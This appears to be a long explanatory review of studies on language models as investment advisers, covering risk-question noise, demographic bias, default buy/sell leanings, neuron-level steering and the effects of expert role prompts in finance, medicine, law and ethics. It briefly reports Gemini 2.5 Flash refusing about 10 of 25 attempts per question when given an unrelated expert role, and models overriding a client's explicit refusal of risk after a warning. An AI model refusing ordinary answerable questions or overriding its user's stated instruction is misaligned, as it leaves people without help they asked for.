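The simplest remedy that Bakshi and colleagues tested was a warning in the prompt that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This lowered the swing by 4 to 9 points in six of the models, but by only 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell to 5.2 points, close to its benchmark of 4.6.

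Judging the warning by the swing alone overstates how well it worked. With the warning, the models recommended an average of 22% in stocks for clients who had refused to take any financial risk, up from 4%, and 6 to 8 points less than before for clients at the two boldest levels. The models moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio and relied more on age. The benchmark also discounts extreme answers, but it pulls each client towards what that client's own facts predict, and it would have changed the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The warning may help a client who refused risk by mistake, but if the client meant it, the model has overridden an explicit instruction.

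The researchers also tried to reduce the swing by giving the models more information. For the Basel–Berlin participants, they added answers to three questions about how likely the person would be to invest part of their income in a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, but the differences between clients shrank about as much. When the researchers divided the swing by the standard deviation of the advice across clients to account for this, six models showed no detectable improvement. The extra answers mainly made the advice more cautious, lowering the average stock share by 6 to 12 points.

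Better questions might work. The three questions concerned particular products, so they did not measure the same attitude three times. If a questionnaire contained three equivalent questions, each with a reliability of 0.47 and independent noise, averaging them would raise the reliability to

3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73

In the earlier division into 100 parts, averaging would cut the noise from 53 parts to about 18 and raise the weight on the answer from 0.33 to 26 / (26 + 18), or about 0.6. The adviser could then respond more strongly to the client with less risk of reacting to noise. Bakshi and colleagues recommend this approach but have not tested it.

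Of the remedies, asking the client about the change worked best. In this test, the model saw each of 200 clients' 2007 answers, presented as the previous answer, followed by a new one. Some clients repeated their previous answer. Others gave an answer one level away and, when the adviser asked why, gave one of two scripted explanations: they had misunderstood the statements, or they had deliberately changed their preference. Good advice should change after a deliberate change of preference but not after a misunderstanding. The table shows the average change in the advice, in percentage points, across the seven models.

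| What the model received | Movement after a misunderstanding | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new answer | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning reduced the model's response to mistaken and deliberate changes equally, because the model could not distinguish them. The reply removed nearly all of the unwanted shifts in recommendations and slightly strengthened the response to deliberate changes. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from the information.

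This is close to the best result the question could have. A client who says that the previous answer still holds gives the model almost the same information as one who never changed their answer, so a steady recommendation mainly shows that the models understood the correction. The question also offered uncertainty as a reason for the change, but none of the scripted clients chose it. Real people may not know why they answered differently, and their explanations could be as noisy as their answers. According to Ross and Lo's summary of *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a study with real users, models matched human advisers at drawing out preferences, but their advice could go wrong when they misjudged those preferences.

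### Changing the client's gender or race

Some details about a client should not change the recommendation once the client's finances are clear. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested this on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with 1,000 client profiles. It used a conjoint design, which varies many attributes at once so that a regression can estimate the effect of each. The nine attributes included risk tolerance, time horizon, income, age, gender and ethnicity. Each model received every profile five times and chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of profiles received the same recommendation all five times.

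The client's risk tolerance and time horizon affected recommendations by far the most. GPT 5.5's recommendations did not detectably change with gender or ethnicity. Claude recommended somewhat riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, with the odds of a riskier recommendation 1.44 times as high for women. Gemini was slightly more cautious with clients who were not White. For one client chosen to be near the boundary between two portfolios, the estimated chance that Gemini would recommend the riskiest portfolio was 37% if the client was White and 27% to 29% if the client was Black, Hispanic or Asian.

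The Gemini result is tentative. The tests for each model count all five answers to a profile as separate evidence, although the answers are usually identical, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. When the researchers ran Gemini once per profile at a temperature of zero, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. They found no gender effect in GPT 5.5, but the experiment could easily have missed one that raised a client's chance of a riskier portfolio from 50% to nearly 60%.

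The profiles also stated the client's risk tolerance, goal and horizon, so a model had little reason to infer them from gender. Fieberg and colleagues, who also gave the models structured profiles, found no gender discrimination but did find signs of home bias, a preference for investments from the client's own country. Ordinary requests contain less of this information. GPT-5.2 recommended different stock allocations to men and women, and Choukhmane and colleagues attribute one third of that difference to gender labels on otherwise identical prompts.

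Quartz (2026) reports that Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini tested the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in one week of August 2025. They asked how much a household should keep in emergency savings, how fast it should draw down retirement savings, and how it should invest $300,000 with a low tolerance for risk. The prompts for each question differed only in whether the head of the household was a White man, a White woman or an African American man.

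DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds to the African American man and 30% to the other two, a difference of $135,000. But Meta AI recommended the most stocks to the African American man, so the chatbots did not share one bias. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the University of Georgia's account of the study, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency savings to women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 to everyone. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement to everyone, but Quartz reports that two of them suggested 5% for some households.

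Neither account includes a measure of how much the answers changed when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. A gap of 45 points is too large to dismiss easily as variation between repeats, but it comes from the most striking of many comparisons. The study also tested free chatbots from August 2025, which are now well out of date. It is therefore weaker evidence about current models than the conjoint experiment.

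Chatterjee suggests that a chatbot may recommend larger emergency savings for minority men because it associates them with longer job searches. If their searches do take longer on average, the recommendation isn't arbitrary. But it applies a group average to a person who may have a secure job, and an adviser could ask about job security directly.

The choice of model can affect a recommendation more than the client's gender or ethnicity. In the conjoint experiment, the estimated chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio to the same borderline client was 4% for GPT 5.5, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. GPT 5.5 and Gemini also recommended less risk for money intended for education than for retirement, while Claude recommended more. In the seven-chatbot study, recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 across the chatbots.

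## Default leanings and measurements inside the model

Given the same facts and instructions, GPT 5.5, Claude and Gemini treated the same borderline client differently, so the difference came from the models themselves. A model's default leaning is what it tends to recommend when it has no role and the evidence is balanced. Researchers measure every role effect against a baseline, and the default leaning affects whether that baseline is neutral.

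### Equal arguments for buying and selling

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 427 US companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years. For each company, a seventh model invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell its shares. One reason to buy Microsoft was a forthcoming quantum computing service for businesses. Each reason came with a predicted 5% rise or 5% fall in the share price, so the two sides cancelled out. The six models could answer only "buy" or "sell", and each decided ten times per company, with the reasons in a new random order each time.

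The preference score for a company is

preference score = |buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10

Seven purchases and three sales give a score of 0.4, as does the reverse. Ten fair coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average, because they often split unevenly. The table gives the average score for all companies, for the largest quarter by market value, and for the smallest quarter.

| Model | All companies | Largest quarter | Smallest quarter |
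|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer about nine times out of ten although the arguments were balanced, while GPT-4.1 split about seven to three. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, probably because the training text contains more about them. But the score measures how strongly a model leaned, not in which direction, so some of the stronger leanings on larger companies may have been towards selling. Even the smallest quarter of the companies are S&P 500 members, so the comparison shows little about small companies.

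The pattern fits the result for DeepSeek V3.1, a close relative of DeepSeek-V3, in which more spillover remained for smaller companies. Perhaps the prompt has more influence when the model has less information about the company.

Differences between sectors are less certain. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Mistral on communication services to 0.96 for Llama on energy. Lee and colleagues tested the gaps by comparing each model's highest- and lowest-scoring sectors. Gemini's p-value of 0.035 is weak evidence of a difference, because the two sectors compared were the most extreme of 55 possible pairs among the 11 sectors.

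The researchers then strengthened the arguments against each model's usual decision in its highest-scoring sector. When the models saw only opposing arguments, they reversed nearly every decision. When they saw two arguments in favour and three against, they reversed far fewer, especially Llama and DeepSeek. Another test used equal numbers of arguments on each side but raised the claimed effect of the opposing ones to as much as 15%, compared with 5% for the supporting ones. Most models still reversed fewer than 60% of their decisions.

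Some resistance is reasonable, since a model may have information about a company that a few invented arguments leave out. But if the stated effects are right, a share with equal numbers of predicted 15% falls and 5% rises is a poor purchase, whatever the company's reputation.

All six models date from 2025 and are several generations old. Lee and colleagues also warn that a model that reasons before answering could add up the percentages, and the test would then measure arithmetic. The size of these scores is therefore a poor guide to current models.

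### Favourite products and themes

Most people who ask for investment ideas supply no arguments, so the model has to draw on what it learned in training. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 16,200 prompts about shares, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products to seven models. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount and close to 1 when a few receive nearly everything. The index averaged 0.95 for shares. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it. A high index isn't necessarily a fault, because a fund that tracks the whole US market also puts a large part of its money into these two companies.

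*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people of different ages and risk tolerance, then compared the recommended portfolios with a world index fund. The portfolios put more into US shares and single sectors than the fund did, followed recent trends more closely, and relied more on actively managed and costly products. Warnings in the prompt removed only part of the difference.

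The trend-following seems to contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, who also tested momentum arguments, which say that recent winners will keep rising, against contrarian ones, which say that recent losers will recover. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, four of them significantly so. The two studies used different models and different tasks, and a default measured in one task may not hold in another. A model asked to name companies may favour those recently in the news, but still choose the argument for a recovery when given both sides.

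Newer models often suggest AI as an investment. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for five ranked recommendations. AI appeared in 41% of the lists about investing and in nearly every list about what to study or what company to start. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. All their questions asked for the best options "right now" or something similar, which makes AI a more likely answer.

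In the salary test, replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, while keeping every other detail the same, raised the predicted salary by 10%. In the matched official records used as a benchmark, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. The same models may also overestimate the returns on AI shares, but this is an inference that the study did not test.

### Moving the leaning with one internal number

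In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used the same 427 companies and balanced design, but kept the sign of the score. They tested five open-weight models. Qwen3-8B chose to buy in 79% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 81%, while DeepSeek-R1-14B (55%), Gemma 4 12B (50%) and Mistral Small 24B (49%) were close to an even split.

Park and colleagues also changed the leaning by altering the model's internal computation. Each layer of a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every token the model reads or writes. The researchers chose one of these numbers, which they call a neuron, and added a constant to it at every token, without changing the prompt or the model's trained weights.

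To find a suitable neuron, they calculated how much a small change in each one would affect the gap between the scores for "buy" and "sell". For the most promising neurons, they used half of the companies to work out which constant would produce a given share of purchases. They kept the neuron whose constants worked best on the other half. In all five models, changing the constant moved the decisions steadily in one direction, and in four of them the decisions covered nearly the whole range from always selling to always buying.

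Setting Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout to an even split between buying and selling changed 29.6% and 32.5% of their decisions, respectively. Reducing purchases from 79% to 50% requires changing at least 29% of decisions from buy to sell, so almost every change was in that direction. DeepSeek-R1-14B's share of purchases fell by only about 4 points, yet 21% of its decisions changed, so roughly 13% went from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. This model writes out long reasoning before it decides, and a small disturbance can change that reasoning.

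A setting that produces an even split could have made the models indifferent to the evidence. To check, Park and colleagues varied the arguments from four negative ones to four positive ones and fitted the curve

score = tanh(k × (x − δ))

The score runs from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). Here x is the balance of the arguments, δ is the value of x at which the model is undecided, and k is how strongly the model responds to the evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the adjustment moved δ from −0.35 to 0.02 but changed k only from 1.8 to 2.0.

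On a scale x from −1 (four negative arguments) to 1 (four positive ones), three negative arguments and one positive one give x = −0.5. At that value, the fitted curve implies that the model would buy 36% of the time before the adjustment and 11% of the time after it. The unadjusted model already responded to evidence, but its default leaning had shifted the point at which it became more likely to buy than not.

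This is good evidence that a model can have a general stance separate from how it weighs the evidence. It doesn't show that the stance is stored in one place, because several other neurons in Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well, and so did established methods that alter thousands of numbers at once. It also doesn't show that a role prompt acts through the same neuron.

The adjustment also changed the reasons the models gave. Given the same arguments about Boeing, Qwen3-8B first recommended buying because of a defence contract and more efficient production. After the adjustment, it recommended selling because of weak cash flow and operational problems. The change came from a constant that appears in neither explanation, so a fluent justification is poor evidence of what produced a recommendation.

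When Qwen3-8B could search companies' earnings calls itself, its default leaning towards buying was even stronger. Setting that leaning to neutral increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in the model's search queries and by 41% in the passages it opened. A default leaning can therefore influence which evidence a model collects.

### Whether a neutral baseline exists

A developer might try to remove a leaning by changing the prompt, and Park and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The first told the model its measured leaning, or that it had no strong one. The second gave it the role of a quantitative analyst with no prior preference for buying or selling. The third removed the company's name. The table gives the share of decisions to buy.

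| Model | Nothing added | Told about its leaning | Neutral analyst role | Name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 75% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 55% | 84% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50% | 93% | 67% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 100% | 75% | 83% |

Gemma and Mistral were balanced to begin with, and every attempt to keep them neutral made them favour buying. This included the neutral analyst role, although it made the two models with a strong leaning more balanced. A role that sounds neutral is therefore not a safe baseline, and this also applies to the baseline analyst used by Asaad and colleagues. The role effects they report are real, but they are differences between two roles rather than departures from a neutral baseline.

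Removing a company's name also tests whether leanings come from a model's knowledge of the company. Llama's leaning disappeared, as expected if they do, but most of Qwen3-8B's remained.

An even split between buying and selling across all companies can also hide leanings about individual ones. Park and colleagues found Mistral Small 24B balanced overall, but Lee and colleagues measured its average preference score at 0.42, well above the 0.25 expected from coin tosses. The model probably leaned towards buying some companies and selling others.

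An even split between buying and selling may be the wrong answer even when the arguments about a company cancel out. An investor who believes that shares usually rise, and who has to choose one or the other, should buy every time. Park and colleagues accept that the appropriate stance depends on the investor and the market, and use the even split only as a reference point.

### An instruction that fades

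A system prompt can also set a stance, but its effect may weaken as the prompt gets longer. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a bearish instruction, one that favours selling, and separately adjusted the neuron until the adjustment had the same effect as the instruction on a short prompt. They then lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 tokens by inserting earnings calls from unrelated companies, always keeping the relevant evidence just before the request. The instruction's effect faded steadily as the prompt grew, while the adjustment's effect persisted.

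The comparison gives the adjustment an advantage, because it is applied at every token while the instruction appears only once, at the start. Repeating the instruction near the end might have preserved its effect. The result also comes from one small model. Still, most experiments on roles use short prompts, so their results may overstate how much a role matters after a client has pasted in fifty pages of pension documents. As the role's influence weakens, the advice may return to the model's default leaning.

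### How models represent characters

Other researchers have looked for whole characters inside models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common tool, the persona vector. Researchers record the model's internal numbers while it displays a trait and while it does not, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

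In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to map 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each role in five ways, asked 240 questions with each prompt, and averaged the models' internal activity. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was at the professional end.

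They also pushed two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, towards the assistant end. The models then described themselves more often as helpers such as therapists and consultants. The assistant character therefore seems to build on human professionals in the training text.

Lu and colleagues did not test investment advice, so what follows is inference. The analyst and consultant roles are close to the default assistant, which suggests that a financial job title changes the model's overall character very little. Yet in Llama 3.3 70B, which Asaad and colleagues also tested, the short-seller role lowered the neutral score by 0.43 on identical text. If the short-seller role is also close to the default assistant, distance from the default poorly predicts how much a role changes advice.

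Models can also drift from their default character without a role prompt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users were in emotional distress or pressed the models about their own nature. A client who panics after a market crash might have the same effect, though this study included no requests for financial advice.

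The closest evidence on risk from inside a model is in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025). The study had Gemma 2 9B choose between gambles 3,000 times and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked its preferences. Adding this pattern made the model choose riskier gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A pattern derived from words associated with risk and safety had little effect on the choices, so a model's representation of the word "risk" is evidently different from its willingness to take risks. These results don't show that the same pattern would change a recommended share of stocks, or that the title "risk manager" activates it.

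### Three explanations of role effects

A role may change advice because the model imitates how people in that role write. Its training text includes short sellers' attacks on companies, and the role makes similar text more probable. This explanation fits with the assistant itself, which seems to derive from human professionals. But real sell-side analysts, who write research for brokers' clients, are known for recommending buying far more often than selling, and assigning that role hardly changed the neutral score in most models. Imitation may therefore explain an answer's tone better than its conclusion.

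The model may instead follow a goal implied by the role, which would explain why roles focused on bad news had the largest effects. The neutral analyst role is harder to explain this way, because its goal was to weigh both sides evenly, yet Mistral's purchase rate rose from 49% to 75%. Mistral may have misapplied the goal, since the instruction was long and mentioned buying several times.

On the third account, the role shifts the model's general stance, much as Park and colleagues did with their constant. Such a shift should change the level of the scores more than their order, and Asaad and colleagues found this pattern. They also compared DeepSeek V3.1's written reasons under each role with those of the baseline analyst, where a similarity of 1 is the closest possible match. Giving every role the same passages raised the typical similarity from 0.72 to 0.81, and then moving the outlook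 from the role to a user profile raised it only to 0.85. The second step had a larger effect on the scores than the first. Assigning a role thus seems to change the verdict more than the facts under discussion, as a shift in stance would. The credit analyst fits this account less well, because that role probably changed the question the model was answering.

These accounts can all be partly true. The obedience account is about which part of the prompt matters, while the stance account is about what changes inside the model, so a goal implied by the prompt could work by shifting the model's stance. The model could have learned by imitation which stance belongs to a short seller. The evidence for goals is the most direct because it comes from role prompts. The evidence for a stance comes mostly from models that weren't given roles, so applying it to role effects is still an inference.

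Park and colleagues' graded evidence could help distinguish between the last two accounts. If a short-seller role only shifts the model's stance, it should move the tipping point without changing how the model responds to evidence. If the model is following an instruction to look for problems, the role should matter most when there are negative arguments to find, and very little when all four arguments are positive.

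Researchers could also copy a model's internal activity from one role to another. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions, copying activity from an identity that answered correctly into one that did not, to see whether the answer changed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) made a similar swap between versions of a small model from before and after training, and found that the middle layers carried most of the behaviour the model had learned under a persona. To test advice, researchers could copy a short seller's activity into the baseline analyst while both read the same filing, and check whether the neutral score falls.

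## Role prompts outside finance

Nobody can check whether the short seller's lower scores were closer to the truth than the baseline analyst's. Researchers can check accuracy on questions with known answers, and can also test whether an expert role helps a model use knowledge it would otherwise leave out.

### Expert roles on exam questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six OpenAI and Google models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One set had 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a doctorate in the subject score about 65%. The other had 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of twelve prompts. One prompt assigned no role, and eight told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or economics. The other three told it that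 it was a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On the science questions, no expert role significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain was 9.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the young child role, which was probably a quirk of that model. On the other set, expert roles produced no significant gains for five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with expert roles, including by 8.9 points with the engineering expert.

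The 95% confidence interval for that last gain is 3.3 to 14.8 points. If the other comparisons were about as precise, the test would usually have missed a true gain of 3 or 4 points. The test is therefore good evidence against a large general benefit, but not against a small one. The baseline had a system prompt that described the model as a very intelligent assistant, so the test measures what a particular field of expertise adds to that description.

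The roles did affect the models' answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the toddler role cut accuracy in four of the six models. A role can lead a model to use less of its knowledge, but it can't add to that knowledge.

The wrong expert role could also stop a model from answering. When prompted to act as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A chatbot prompted to act as a mortgage specialist might also refuse to answer a customer's question about a pension.

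### Tests that find a gain

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) had more favourable results with nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best, and when it played an expert in the question's subfield, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. But when Gemma 2 27B played an expert in a very narrow topic, it got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

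Irrelevant details also changed the scores. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This was the largest drop among many such personas, so chance inflates it, but it is too large to be chance alone. An expert title may therefore also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to expertise.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, attribute the mixed findings to the type of task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a short expert prompt lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks that another model graded out of 10, expert roles raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 but lowered the score for coding by the same amount. They propose that a role strengthens what a model learned from instruction training, such as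 following a format or tone, but interferes with its recall of facts.

Hu and colleagues also compared prompts that assigned the role of an expert in the task's field with prompts that assigned a random expert. In two models trained on step-by-step reasoning, every role raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field, and the matching expert had little or no advantage over the random one. The researchers attribute these gains to the longer prompt. A gain over a prompt without a role is therefore not enough to show that the model is using the role's expertise.

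Performance sometimes improves as the role becomes more specialised. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy cases, changed the role from AI assistant to medical assistant, neurologist and finally expert epileptologist. GPT-4's performance rose by 13.68% and Mixtral 8×7B's by 4.47%. Their stated confidence rose by 9% and 8% respectively, so Mixtral's confidence rose more than its performance. The word "epileptologist" may also have helped by hinting that the patient had epilepsy, which is information about the case rather than medical skill.

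### An emergency doctor and routine patients

A medical experiment shows that a role prompt can raise a model's accuracy without improving its judgement. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five open medical models decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The prompts differed only in the line that gave the model the role of emergency physician, emergency nurse or helpful assistant, and a fourth version omitted that line. The cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 routine ones.

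The medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 points. This alone could explain why the roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 points but lowered it on the routine cases by about 10.

Suppose that 90% of the patients in the first group and 20% in the second need emergency care. Without a role, a model recommends emergency care to 70% of the patients who need it and 20% of those who don't, so it is right for 71% of the first group and 78% of the second. If a role raises both rates by 20 points, to 90% and 40%, accuracy rises to 87% in the first group and falls to 66% in the second. The gap between the two rates is still 50 points, so the model is hardly any better at distinguishing patients who need emergency care from those who don't. But a researcher who tested only the first group could easily conclude that the role added medical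 skill.

This resembles the finance results, in which a role seemed to shift the model's general stance. It also complicates the idea that a prompt's goal matters more than its title. The short seller's prompt included detailed instructions, while here a title was enough. However, "emergency physician" clearly implies the goal of not missing an emergency.

Describing the physician as cautious or bold had less predictable effects. Two models chose emergency care more often as the cautious physician than as the bold one, and two others chose it less often. A developer therefore can't assume that describing a role as cautious will make a model's recommendations more cautious. The risk manager role had similarly unpredictable effects in finance.

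### What a changed answer is worth as evidence

If a role doesn't make a model more accurate in these tests, where the answers are known, then a changed answer to an uncertain question is weak evidence that the role has added expertise.

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 20% chance that the role of pension expert adds real expertise to a recommended stock share. If it does, the recommendation changes with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't, the recommendation still changes with a probability of 70%, because roles also shift answers for other reasons. After seeing a change, the saver should put the chance of added expertise at

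0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%

The probabilities are invented, but a change can't tell the saver much if it is almost as likely without added expertise as with it.

Defenders of role prompts could argue that exams are a poor test of them. A multiple-choice question gives most of the relevant facts and requires one answer, but much of an adviser's skill is raising issues the client has not considered. Even Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, which argues against using expert roles to improve factual accuracy, accepts that a compliance officer and a sales executive will flag different risks and opportunities.

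Some evidence supports this reply. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and ran them on eight models with and without the role. Another model graded the answers against a checklist. The role raised scores for expert depth by 1 to 20 percentage points in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, and longer answers did not fully explain the gains.

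However, the role made all eight models 17 to 30 points worse at following exact instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Hu and colleagues found that expert roles improve format, but their grader gave higher scores to answers that looked well structured, while Ji and colleagues checked each rule mechanically. Both findings can be true because an answer can look more professional and still break the rules.

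*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open questions. A second model chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles for each question, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 5. Compared with no role, the chosen role raised the average score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed. On questions that asked for advice, answers with the chosen role scored only 0.03 points higher overall, and in finance the answers without a role scored best.

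The argument that a role adds relevant considerations is therefore more convincing when a client asks for the risks of a plan than when she asks for a percentage. For example, a model in the role of a pension expert might recommend fewer stocks because the client may have to retire early. If that risk explains the recommendation, the answer should mention it, and a model without the role should also recommend fewer stocks once its prompt includes the risk. If the model without the role doesn't, the expert's lower figure probably reflects a different stance rather than the extra consideration.

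### Legal roles

In law, the cleanest comparisons use exam questions, on which Basil and colleagues found no general benefit from matching the expert persona to the question's field. Evidence on less certain legal judgements is weaker.

Cho and colleagues, who gave each legal role different instructions, also measured which facts from a judgment each summary included. Models extracted the facts, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and checked which ones appeared in the summary. Summaries for a defence lawyer included favourable facts 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, depending on which model did the checking. Summaries without a role favoured the defence by nearly 5 points, so the lawyer's role did not make the choice of facts more partisan than the default, although these differences are small and uncertain.

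Three people with legal training still noticed a slant when they read summaries of five criminal cases. They considered all the defence summaries by OpenAI's o1 favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The slant may come more from how the summaries presented the arguments than from which facts they included, which would be unsurprising given the lawyer's instructions.

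*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models the backgrounds of different jurors and asked for verdicts in criminal cases. It also told them that this background might affect their decision, so that instruction could explain a changed verdict. Neither experiment changes only the profession while the model judges a contested case. The small effect on court opinions in the filings study is therefore the best available indication of whether the finance pattern holds in law, and it suggests that roles matter less in law than in finance.

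### Repeat noise and personas in moral judgements

Moral questions have no answer key either. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much models' answers vary when the same character repeats a question and, separately, how much they vary between characters. Fifteen models played 100 characters and answered 30 questions from a standard questionnaire about moral values, such as how much loyalty or avoiding harm matters. They answered each question on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1.

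The two measures are

robustness = 1 / (average of σ over all characters and questions)

susceptibility = average of τ over all questions

Here σ is the standard deviation of one character's repeated answers to one question, and τ is the standard deviation of the characters' average answers to that question. If one character always answers 4 and another always answers 2, σ is 0 for both and τ is 1.

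Robustness ranged from about 3.3 in DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average standard deviation between repeats was 0.30 rating points in the least robust models and 0.01 in the most robust. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. Answers therefore varied at least twice as much between characters as between repeats, even in the least robust models.

Repeatability and susceptibility to personas were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (−0.03), although with so few models the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. A bank should still not assume that a role has little influence because a model's answers are steady. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also the most repeatable model in Sun and colleagues' investment task, could give nearly identical answers each time but change them when its persona changed.

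The 33-fold difference applies only at this low temperature, because robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises. High susceptibility is not necessarily a fault, since characters with different values should give different moral answers.

### Keeping a role across tasks

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested whether a chatbot's character stays the same across different tasks. They gave five open models personas based on occupation, personality, politics or happiness. The models then answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions and held short conversations, with five runs in all. GPT-4o labelled the traits in the open-ended answers.

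They measured consistency with entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

where P(x) is the share of answers with label x and n is the number of possible labels. An entropy of 0 means that every answer has the same label, and 1 means that the answers are spread evenly. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

Occupations were among the more consistent personas. In Llama 3.3 70B, their entropy averaged 0.23, compared with 0.40 for political personas (lower is more consistent). But in single answers and conversations, traits that the prompt assigned were no more consistent than traits it left open. Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because neutral answers count as inconsistent and an economist persona has little reason to mention economics when asked about music.

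A job title can also bring in traits that nobody chose. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the economist persona seemed introverted and the other occupations extroverted. But none of the tasks involved making a recommendation, so a model that keeps an occupation's style might still recommend different allocations to stocks in a form and in a conversation.

### Brands for different buyers

Recommending a product is closer to investment advice, because there is often no single best choice. For *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sent 2,000 requests such as "best CRM software" (software for managing customers) to two models that could search the web. Each request began with one of ten descriptions of the buyer, such as the founder of a one-person company or a purchasing executive at a large one. The paper calls these descriptions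 personas, but they are profiles of the user, so a change in the recommendations may be appropriate.

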